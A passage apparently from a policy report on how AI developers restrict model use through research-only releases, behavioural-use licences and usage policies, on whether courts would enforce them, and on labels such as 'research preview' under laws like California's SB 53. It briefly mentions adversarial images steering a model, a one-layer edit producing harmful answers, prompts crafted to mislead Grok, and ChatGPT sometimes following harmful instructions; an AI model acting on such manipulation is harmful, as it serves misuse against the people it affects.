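For comparison, they looked at 137 papers that used closed models and found almost nothing but prompting. Their first search found no fine-tuning of closed models, and a targeted search added eight papers. Commercial APIs offer some fine-tuning, but customers learn little about how it changes the model.

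Safety research benefits from access to a model's internals. In one study, researchers used this access to design images that let them control a model's output, with a success rate of more than 80%. In another, a small edit to one layer made a model give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. Providers could support more of this work through APIs that give deeper access, but Miller and colleagues expect them to hold back because that access could expose valuable intellectual property.

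The study makes a good case for sharing weights with researchers, but a weaker one for the research-only label. Its sample includes Llama 2 and Mistral's models, which companies may also use commercially, and researchers did the same kinds of work with these as with the research-only models. About half of the papers had at least one author at a company. A non-commercial licence can be difficult for these authors because their employers may want to use the results.

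### What the gate achieved

Meta's application process kept LLaMA from the general public for about a week before the weights leaked. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 for about nine months, sharing it with only a few partners in that time. Meta had to trust every recipient not to share the files, and a leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows.

The licence probably held back companies for longer. The evidence is indirect, because researchers did not start counting breaches of non-commercial terms until later. But Together and OpenAssistant put considerable work into alternatives that businesses could use, and demand for these would have been lower if companies had felt free to build on LLaMA.

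After the leak, Meta could end a licence and have public copies removed. These steps made the model harder to find and gave law-abiding companies a reason to avoid it, but they did not delete private copies.

The public record contains little harm traced to the leak. In March, The Verge noted that there was no documented wave of malicious use of language models. By June, the senators could point to people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with matches. They also cited Alpaca's wrong answers, but Alpaca came from authorised access. Because they were arguing against the release, they would surely have mentioned any serious incident they knew of. But Meta, like OpenAI with GPT-2, could not see what people did with their copies, so the leak may have contributed to harm that nobody could trace to it.

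It also became less important as other models appeared. By June, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA. Manning concluded that releasing LLaMA had made little difference to the spread of language models. That may be true over the longer run, but Falcon was not yet available when LLaMA leaked in March.

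### Three reasons for a research-only label

Developers limit models to research for at least three reasons: they have not made the model safe enough for products, they trained it on data with its own restrictions, or they want to keep the market for themselves. Readers can't tell from a "non-commercial" licence which reason applies.

Meta cited safety as its reason for releasing OPT for research only. Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before companies deployed it, and they published test results that supported their caution. A developer can lift such a restriction after more testing and training. Until then, a hospital or school has good reason to follow it even if nobody enforces it.

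Training data can lead to the same label, as with NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2. The model converts text into lists of numbers that a search system can compare, so that a chatbot can find relevant passages in a company's documents. Its card says that people should not use it "for any commercial purpose" and refers businesses to NVIDIA's paid NeMo Retriever service. An NVIDIA representative explained on Hugging Face in May 2025 that the company had trained the model on non-commercial datasets. *The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) identifies MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset intended for non-commercial research, as the likely source of the restriction. Safety testing cannot remove such a restriction, and neither can hosting. The paper points out that the same terms apply when a customer reaches NV-Embed-v2 through NVIDIA's servers.

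They also examined four leading systems for answering questions that require several documents. Three depended on NV-Embed-v2 for their best results, and none of the three papers mentioned its licence. A company that copied one of these three could break the licence without knowing it.

To find out how much search quality businesses lost to the restriction, Sanchez and Dehnad compared 13 such models on 1,000 questions, counting how many of the passages needed to answer each question appeared in the first five results. Until July 2026, the best commercially licensed model trailed NV-Embed-v2 by 2.31 percentage points. NVIDIA then released Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which scored 0.24 points higher than NV-Embed-v2, a statistical tie. Companies may use the new model commercially and run it on their own machines without paying NVIDIA.

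NVIDIA seems more likely to have restricted NV-Embed-v2 because of its data than to protect its sales, since it later gave away a comparable model that competes with its own paid products. But the referral to a paid service might suggest the sales motive, and a buyer could not have told from the label alone which reason applied.

Companies rarely say that they restrict a model to protect their own market, so outsiders usually have to infer it. Licence wording sometimes makes this motive easy to infer. Examples include OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competitors, which also constrained Alpaca, and some of the terms in Llama 2's licence.

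### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA and six weeks after the senators' letter. In the model card, Meta describes the model as intended for "commercial and research use in English". Most companies could now build products on it without negotiating with Meta, provided they followed the acceptable use policy in the licence.

The exception was any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date, which had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Fortune (2023) saw this as an attempt to lock out rivals and discussed Snap and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) also forbids using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Neither term has an obvious safety purpose. Meta could refuse a large competitor with hundreds of safety specialists, even though a small firm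 with none could use Llama 2.

Meta had done more safety work this time. It offered versions tuned for conversation alongside the pretrained models, and said it would use feedback from users to make them safer. But better safety can explain only part of the change, because Meta also licensed the pretrained models for commercial use, even though the lack of such tuning was the main reason for caution given in LLaMA's model card.

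The companies building products took over evaluating risk. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* explains how to define the intended use, set content policies, prepare data and fine-tune the model. Vicuna's developers based version 1.5 on Llama 2, which brought their model under the new licence and allowed commercial use.

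## 2022 to 2025: use restrictions in licences and policies, and their legal force

Llama 2's licence, released in 2023, allowed most companies to build products with the model but prohibited a list of uses. BigScience, an international research coalition, had released its language model BLOOM on similar terms in 2022. Such licences give a company the same permission as a university and restrict what either may do with the model. By 2025 tens of thousands of models had licences with lists of prohibited uses. No developer was known to have sued anyone for violating these restrictions, and it was doubtful that a court would have enforced them.

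### How a behavioural-use licence works

A behavioural-use licence lists prohibited uses and requires anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, to pass on the list too. Copyleft software licences use the same technique to keep modified versions open. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and publishes the result, it must attach BigScience's prohibitions, and so must anyone who builds on the company's version. However, the company only has to repeat the terms. Klyman reports an argument that this makes the restrictions ineffective, because the company has no duty to enforce them against its own users and BigScience cannot sue those users.

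Researchers first proposed such licences in 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) reports interviews with four developers who had chosen one. The developers wanted to publish their work but worried about what people would do with it, a concern the usual open-source licences did not address. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", which helps explain why so many developers reuse a template. The best known is the Responsible AI License (RAIL). Some of the researchers helped to devise it, and they favour its wider use.

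### BLOOM, Llama and Gemma

BLOOM's licence prohibits, among other things, using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether a person will commit fraud or another crime. Meta put its list of prohibited uses for Llama in an acceptable use policy that forms part of the licence. Google did much the same in 2024 for Gemma, its family of open-weight models.

The three lists forbid many of the same uses in different words. BigScience forbids using BLOOM to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also covers people who promote or facilitate the "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of others. Google's policy for Gemma concentrates on the model's output and forbids generating content that encourages hatred or facilitates "methods of harassment or bullying". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff,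 Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compared such clauses by counting the two-word sequences they share. Most licences overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other, and some were almost identical.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a product is allowed. BLOOM's licence restricts medical advice, and a closely related licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A chatbot that answers patients' questions would break that rule even if a doctor checked every answer. Meta's policy forbids "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including medicine. A clinic that employs licensed doctors could argue that its chatbot complies, although the chatbot itself has no medical licence.

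Meta and Google also used their terms to protect themselves. Llama users must cover Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over their use of the model. Google disclaimed any rights in Gemma's output and made users solely responsible for it. Meta relaxed one commercial restriction in July 2024, when Llama 3.1's licence replaced the ban on using Llama to improve other language models with a requirement that the resulting models' names begin with "Llama". Two months later, Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 added a ban on deliberately removing or getting round the model's safety measures.

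### Three types of RAIL

RAIL licences come in three types. A ResearchRAIL permits only research and also prohibits listed uses. A plain RAIL is for proprietary releases. An OpenRAIL lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, commercially or not, if they observe the prohibitions and pass them on. McDuff and colleagues class BLOOM's licence as an OpenRAIL, although its title says only "RAIL". The Llama and Gemma terms rely on the same mechanism but do not use the name.

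In September 2022, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face had RAIL licences, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24%. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion, because people who published their own versions of the model had to keep its licence. The figures reflect the popularity of a few models as well as the wishes of individual developers. By downloads, RAIL ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

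For the 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million repositories, more than a million of which had no licence. Of the almost 650,000 with a licence, 12.1% (nearly 79,000) used one with behavioural-use clauses, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The researchers describe this as increasing adoption. The number had increased, but the share had roughly halved in 16 months. The two studies may not have grouped licences in exactly the same way, though this is unlikely to account for so large a fall.

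The team also ran a website on which developers could assemble a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 people used it to create 308 licences, for projects that included salmon monitoring, self-driving cars and medical analysis. They chose the research-only type most often. The most popular prohibitions were those against deception, lawbreaking and malware, and the least popular were those about death or bodily harm. People who seek out such a website already want restrictions, so their choices are weak evidence about developers in general, but they suggest that many who worry about misuse also want to keep their models out of commercial products, which an OpenRAIL would not do.

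### What 30 developers prohibit

For his 2024 survey, Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line and recorded the uses each explicitly prohibited, finding 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic had 69 in its policy, the most of any developer, while the Technology Innovation Institute had six in its policy for its Falcon model.

| Explicit restriction | Policies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
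| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Training other models on the output, or building a competing service | 22 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |

All 30 policies prohibit illegal content, so a policy that does not mention child abuse material still bans it. The table shows which prohibitions developers thought worth stating explicitly. Klyman suggests that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to the likely harm. Commercial interest also had a large influence, since nearly three times as many policies protected the developer from competitors as restricted medical advice.

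Developers of open-weight models have far less control over how people use their models than developers of closed ones, but they prohibited slightly more uses on average (24.5 against 20). Many of them had copied a standard RAIL list. Klyman adds that a long list may have little downside for them, because they usually cannot enforce it against individuals. The averages leave out the many open-weight developers with no policy, so they do not show that open-weight models are more restricted overall.

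A company can prohibit a use without doing anything to stop it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites tests in which models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice although their developers' terms ruled out such professional advice. Outsiders also know little about enforcement. In an earlier article, Klyman drew on Stanford's 2023 transparency index of ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but not to enforce them.

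### Whether developers own what they license

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined what would happen if a developer sued in an American court over a breach of its terms. They concluded that most claims, including those based on copyright, would be hard to win.

A condition in a copyright licence has force because the user needs the owner's permission to copy the work. A user who breaks the condition loses that permission, and any further copying infringes the copyright. American courts have enforced open-source software licences on this basis. If the developer has no copyright, the user never needed permission and loses nothing by breaking the condition.

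Henderson and Lemley think AI developers probably have no copyright in a model's output. The US Copyright Office requires a human author and has said that a person who only types a prompt does not control the result closely enough to qualify. The developer has even less influence over any particular answer. Most companies either claim no ownership of output or transfer any rights they may have to the user.

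Copyright may not protect model weights. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Together, the numbers also form a procedure for turning an input into an output, and copyright does not protect procedures.

Courts protect ordinary software, even though it also reaches the user as a file of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from model weights on the ground that it is a translation of code a programmer wrote, whereas the weights are not derived from human text in the same way. A developer would also have difficulty claiming the weights as a compilation of its training data. It seldom owns the data, and telling a court that the weights contain the data would help the writers and publishers who are suing AI companies for copying their work. Copyright probably does protect the small program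 that runs the model, but users can replace that program with another.

This argument relies on an analogy with the Copyright Office's guidance on AI-generated works, not on a ruling about weights. A court could decide that choosing the data and methods is creative enough for copyright to protect the weights. Until a court settles the question, neither side can be sure, which gives a developer a reason to hesitate before suing.

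The uncertainty also affects laws that depend on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of image, video and audio generators to make their licensees preserve a hidden marker in the output. Developers must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the marker. Revocation may achieve very little if the licensee never needed a licence.

### Whether users have agreed

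Without copyright, a developer can still sue a user for breach of contract if the user agreed to one. American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, but not terms merely posted on a website. Courts reach different conclusions when a notice near the sign-in button says that anyone who continues accepts the terms.

Companies that host their models can meet this requirement fairly easily. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 widely available AI tools and found online terms for every one. Meta and Stability AI likewise make people click to accept the terms before downloading weights from the official pages.

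A contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who made it. Other users often republish models, sometimes without the original terms, and a person who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to them. Similarly, if a ChatGPT customer posts a collection of answers online and another company trains a model on them, OpenAI has no contract with that company. It might have a claim against the customer, but only if sharing the answers broke the terms.

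### Contracts that resemble copyright

Even an otherwise valid contract may be unenforceable if it gives the developer much the same control as a copyright would. In the United States, contracts are governed by state law and copyright by federal law, which overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule known as preemption. For example, Congress left facts and ideas free for anyone to copy. If a company could forbid such copying by contract with every visitor to its website, the public would lose that freedom.

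American courts disagree about how far this reasoning goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of a database, because a contract binds only its parties, while copyright applies to everyone. Many courts have followed it. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim.

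In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed the social network X's lawsuit against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". Henderson and Lemley expect judges to see a similarity between X and AI companies, which often claim no copyright in their models' output but still try to control how people use it.

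Bans on training a competing model would be the least likely to survive this test, because they directly control copying and also limit competition. A ban on commercial use has a better chance, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*, which involved such a ban. Restrictions on impersonation, malware or unqualified medical advice have the best chance, because they protect privacy or safety and have little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley worry that companies will nevertheless enforce the bans on competing models first, because those protect their revenue.

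Other US laws do little to strengthen these restrictions. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law, so that a person with lawful access to a system does not violate that law merely by using the access for a forbidden purpose. The Copyright Office has also concluded that bypassing a model's safeguards does not violate the ban on breaking digital locks.

### Remedies and lawsuits

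A developer that won its case might gain very little. To recover damages, it would have to show its own financial loss, which is hard when the people harmed are third parties, such as the victims of a fake video. The person who broke the terms may have no money, and the developer may be unable to enforce the terms against anyone who obtained the model or its output from that person.

By 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order over its use restrictions. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, had sued none of the many users who made sexual images of real people without their consent, although the model's licence prohibits harassing people. The city attorney of San Francisco sued websites that produced such images with altered open models, but did so under public law rather than the models' licences. Meta sent takedown notices over the leaked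 LLaMA weights but gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

Cost alone does not explain this, since some of these companies are among the richest in the world. They may also fear that winning would set a precedent that terms of use are binding. AI companies train their models on material from other people's websites, often against the sites' terms, so such a ruling could harm them more than a few users who break the companies' own terms.

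On 14 July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a South Carolina man in Texas, alleging that he had used its Grok image generator to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* described the case as apparently the first that an AI company had brought against a user over its own system's output. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reported that police had arrested the man earlier in the year. According to Quartz (2026), xAI asked the court for damages, a declaration that he had violated its terms of service and a permanent ban on his use of Grok.

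xAI had reasons of its own to sue. It was defending several cases that blamed Grok for sexual images of people who had not consented. In the complaint it called Grok a "neutral tool" and accused the man of designing prompts to mislead it, as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reported. A judgment on those lines would support xAI's position in the other cases by placing the blame on the user.

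The lawsuit is also an easy case for enforcing use restrictions. xAI hosts Grok, so it dealt directly with the user and its claim does not depend on copyright in the weights. The alleged conduct is a serious crime whatever the terms say, and a ban on it has nothing to do with competition. A win for xAI would show that a provider can sue its own customer over plainly criminal use. It would not settle whether Meta could sue someone who downloaded Llama from another website and used it for a legal purpose that Meta prohibits.

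### Qwen and the permissive licence

Some developers weaken their restrictions further by choosing a licence that contradicts them. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but has released many of them under Apache 2.0, which permanently allows anyone who receives the files to copy, alter and distribute them, on a few conditions such as keeping certain notices. McDuff and colleagues list Qwen among the model families whose licences have no behavioural-use clauses.

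Suppose a firm downloads Qwen from Hugging Face and puts it to a use that Alibaba's policy forbids. Apache 2.0 gives the firm permission if copyright protects the weights, and the firm needs no permission if it doesn't. Alibaba would therefore have to prove that the firm had separately agreed to the policy and that the agreement covered the downloaded copy. It might be able to prove this for a customer of its cloud service, but a firm that has never dealt with Alibaba could rely on the licence.

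The policy would be more likely to bind downloaders if Alibaba wrote it into the licence. The company's own licence for an earlier model, Qwen-VL, limited use by firms with more than 100 million users and prohibited training other models on the output. Those restrictions protected Alibaba's business, however, and Klyman found no acceptable use policy for Qwen-VL.

The French company Mistral divides its users in a similar way. Its terms of service, which apply to customers of its API, contained 38 of the prohibitions in Klyman's survey. But anyone could download the weights of its Mixtral-8x7B model under Apache 2.0 without being bound by those prohibitions. Microsoft releases its small Phi models under the equally permissive MIT licence. It asks users to obey the law and to think carefully before using the models where mistakes could be serious, but this request is not contractually binding.

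Developers have good commercial reasons to accept this loss of control. Klyman notes that a cautious company's lawyers may advise against using a model with use restrictions if a similar one has none. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attached behavioural-use clauses to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and later moved back. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

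### What unenforced terms can do

Defenders of use restrictions, including Klyman, reply that a rule can work without being enforced in court, since most users don't want to break it. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a company may also obey a term it could probably defeat in court, to avoid years of costly litigation. They cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law would not enforce it.

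None of this helps if people don't know the terms. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms and conditions they were accepting. Companies that build products are more likely to employ someone to read them.

For hosted models, the terms also tell customers in advance what could get their account closed, which the provider can do without going to court. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI cited its usage policies when it banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Enforcement here depends on the provider's control of the service, and the published terms make its use of that control more predictable and easier to defend.

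Private terms can also cover conduct that the state cannot prohibit. The US Constitution protects much hateful and false speech from government bans, but it does not stop a company from refusing to serve the people who produce it. Henderson and Lemley see some value in this but would still rather have legislatures ban the worst uses directly, since voters have some influence over statutes and none over a company's terms.

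Use restrictions also deter people whom developers should want to encourage. Llama 3.2's rule against removing safety measures has no exception for researchers testing how easily this can be done. An academic with a university lawyer may abandon such a project because of a rule that criminals ignore. Klyman cites a study that found none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. A developer could easily add an exemption to its policy, so this is an argument for better drafting more than for having no restrictions.

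McDuff and colleagues support use restrictions but concede that developers have very few ways to discover breaches. Existing software can find copies of licensed code, but it cannot detect what somebody is using a model for. They suggest public channels for reporting violations and hidden marks that would identify a model or its output. They warn that people may become cynical about the licences without such tools. A developer who discovered a breach with these tools would still face the legal problems that Henderson and Lemley describe.

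### The open-source objection

Supporters of free and open-source software object to these restrictions on principle. They believe users should have four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it and to share modified versions. A list of prohibited purposes contradicts the first freedom, even if each prohibition is sensible. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, therefore rejects Meta's description of Llama as open source. In 2024 it published a separate definition for AI that keeps the four freedoms.

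Part of the objection is that a developer that restricts use substitutes its own judgement for the law's, for every user in every country, and may judge badly. Henderson and Lemley argue that a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis, for example, could do more harm than good if many developers adopted it. Developers can also restrict political and religious content. DeepSeek's terms of service forbid content that would subvert state power or undermine China's religious policy.

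Behavioural-use licences also make it harder to combine components from different sources. Software developers do this routinely, and standard licences make it manageable because their terms are well known. With behavioural-use licences, a developer who combines two models may have to compare every clause in both licences and follow the stricter one each time. Some combinations are impossible. The GNU General Public License, a widely used copyleft licence, does not allow developers to add restrictions, so someone who builds on code under it may be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL.

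McDuff and colleagues accept the practical point and propose a standard set of clauses, with room for additions in fields such as medicine. This would make the licences easier to read and combine, but it would not satisfy the Open Source Initiative, which rejects any restriction on the purpose of use.

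## 2022 to 2026: previews, experimental releases and the legal meaning of deployment

From late 2022, developers put labels such as "research preview" and "experiment" on chatbots meant for the general public. The labels described how finished the developer thought the product was and, unlike licences and usage policies, did not forbid anything. In 2025 Google said it had not yet published a model card for its best model because the model was experimental. Laws in California and the European Union set their own tests for when a release creates legal duties, and neither test depends on the label.

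### ChatGPT as a "research preview"

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It had trained the underlying model, a successor to GPT-3, with human feedback to hold a conversation and refuse inappropriate requests. OpenAI (2022) announced that ChatGPT would be free during the "research preview" and asked users to report problems, offering them a chance to win up to $500 in API credits.

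OpenAI also listed ChatGPT's known faults. The model sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. It could fail to answer a question and then answer it correctly when it was reworded slightly, and it usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. It sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI had added a filter for unsafe content but expected the filter to miss some of it and to block some harmless text.

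Meta released OPT-175B and LLaMA for research, and required recipients to be doing research. OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a "research release" because OpenAI itself wanted to learn from the people who used it. Users did not have to be researchers or explain what they wanted the chatbot for. In the same announcement, OpenAI called the launch the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two terms.

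ChatGPT gained more than a million users within days, according to OpenAI figures in Nextgov's *One of the Most Powerful AIs Ever Created Makes its Public Debut* (2022). Unlike the social chatbots built on GPT-3 that OpenAI had occasionally approved, ChatGPT was not confined to a few topics.

For users, the label meant that the service was free for the time being and that they should expect mistakes. A patient who read the list of faults might have hesitated to trust an answer about a medicine, but could still ask for one. In February 2023, less than three months after introducing the service as research, OpenAI began signing up American customers for ChatGPT Plus, a subscription at $20 a month.

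### Bard as an "experiment"

Google launched its rival chatbot, Bard, on 21 March 2023. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023), by Google vice-presidents Sissie Hsiao and Eli Collins, called it "an early experiment" and said it ran on a small version of LaMDA, a research model. Users saw a pop-up window that said "Bard is an experiment" and warned that it would not always be right. The announcement included an example in which Bard, asked for easy houseplants, gave the wrong scientific name for one of them.

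Google called Bard an experiment and also placed some limits on it, though it could have done either without the other. People had to join a waitlist, which was at first open only to those in the United States and Britain. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard on topic. Bard also often showed several drafts of an answer, with a button for checking the subject in Google Search.

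Google had commercial reasons for caution. Billions of people reach the internet through its search engine, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that false or disturbing answers from Bard could damage that business. Calling the chatbot an experiment presumably made its errors less embarrassing, but it did not help users who had already acted on them. In May 2023, almost two months after the launch, Hsiao (2023) still described Bard on Google's Malaysian blog as an experiment.

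Neither label caused much dispute at the time. OpenAI and Google had told users the chatbots were unreliable, and no law or public pledge made their duties depend on whether a product was experimental. That changed in July 2023, when leading AI companies began promising governments they would publish safety reports on their most powerful models.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google gave the public access to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card. That week the AI policy newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

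Google said that an experimental release did not need a model card yet and that it planned to publish one when the model became generally available. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the report had still not appeared a week later.

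The six-page card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. By then Google was calling the model a "preview". People could use it through Google AI Studio, a site for developers, and through Google Labs products, with some limits, and Google had said it was making the model widely available to American college students. Google published the card before the final version was ready, so the model's unfinished state cannot have prevented it from publishing a card earlier. Google promised a more detailed technical report with the final version, and appears to have published it in late June.

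Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked important results, such as whether testers had been able to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations that Bankston considered. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them but decided to withhold the results until all its users had the model. The second is closer to Google's account. People outside the company were already using the model but could not tell which explanation was true.

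### What Google had promised

Critics pointed to three voluntary pledges that Google had made to governments.

| Pledge | Date | What Google agreed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Reports on significant public releases of models more powerful than the current industry frontier, including safety tests, limitations and effects on society |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate areas of use |
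| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | The same, with information on how it assesses risks and whether outsiders such as governments take part |

Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Its one good argument was that the wording critics quoted set no deadline, so a company that published a report three weeks late would still have met the requirement to publish. The Seoul pledge also allowed companies to withhold information that was commercially sensitive or would increase risk.

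The White House pledge is harder to reconcile with what Google did. It covered "all new significant model public releases" above the industry frontier. It made no exception for experimental releases, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its competitors. A safety report is also most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. Transformer argued that, where companies regulate themselves, publication is the only way outsiders can check whether they tested a model at all. Google probably met the literal terms of its pledges in the end, but for three weeks the public had the model without the information the pledges were meant to provide.

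In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, published by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that the model card had no substantive detail about outside testing. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports, and the names of all outside testers with the dates of their tests.

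Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. The company had not answered Fortune's questions about this in April. Its statement did not address the lawmakers' definition of deployment, which would have ruled out Google's original explanation.

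### OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did publish a safety report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in steps before answering and scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI based its argument on how the model ranked against others, whereas Google had based its argument on the status of the release. OpenAI's argument fits the White House pledge better, since the pledge covered only models more powerful than the current frontier. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that it had tested and found to carry some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether the newer model's risks were high enough to rule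 out release.

The argument also becomes easier to make as a company's best model improves. A developer that releases one very strong model can describe any slightly weaker model as behind the frontier, even one that would have needed a report a few months earlier. But releasing a stronger model does not make the weaker ones any less able to help someone do harm.

### California's definition of "deploy"

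California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

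*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition does not mention price, the number of users or whether the developer considers the model finished. The only exception is for access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier ...".

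Gemini 2.5 Pro came out nine months before the law took effect, so applying the definition to it is hypothetical and assumes that Google used enough computing power to reach the threshold. Google made the model available to third parties on 25 March 2025, so whether that counts as deployment under the definition depends on whether the exception covers an experimental release.

Google could argue that it does, because the company released the model early to collect feedback and improve it. The statute does not specify whether the developer's or the user's purpose counts. But if collecting feedback were enough, almost any developer could avoid the duty by asking its customers for comments, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The exception makes more sense if it covers people who receive a model to work on it or test it, such as contractors and safety institutes. Students who use Gemini for their coursework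 are not evaluating it in that sense, even if Google learns something from them. The purpose must also be the "primary" one. Google was advertising the model's benchmark results and offering it through its own products, which suggests that it wanted people to use the model as well as test it. The experimental release would therefore probably have counted as deployment.

If so, Google would have had to publish its report by 25 March. Because its annual revenue is above $500 million, it would have counted as a large developer under SB 53 and would have had to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators had taken part. Fortune could not find out the extent of the evaluators' involvement in April, and the lawmakers were still asking about it in August. However, the law requires only summaries and lets developers remove trade secrets and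 details that would endanger public safety, so a six-page card might well have been enough.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would not exempt it from reporting under SB 53 either, because the threshold depends on the computing power used in training. OpenAI would owe a report if GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, and only then, regardless of how many better models it had. A computing threshold is easier to apply than a comparison of benchmark scores, though a model trained with less computing power may still be dangerous. Partly for this reason, OpenAI now keeps two sets of rules. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the EU, and says its older *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on such thresholds.

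A transparency report must also state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers used to choose whether to include this information in a model card, but California now requires it to be published for the largest models. This requirement neither obliges developers to enforce the restrictions nor makes them binding on users, so it does not change the position of a downstream developer who ignores them.

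### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White give its effective date as 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with the legislature, which passed them in March 2026. The amendments replaced the entire original article, and the law firm Davis Polk finds that the final version follows California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a state body will be able to make detailed rules.

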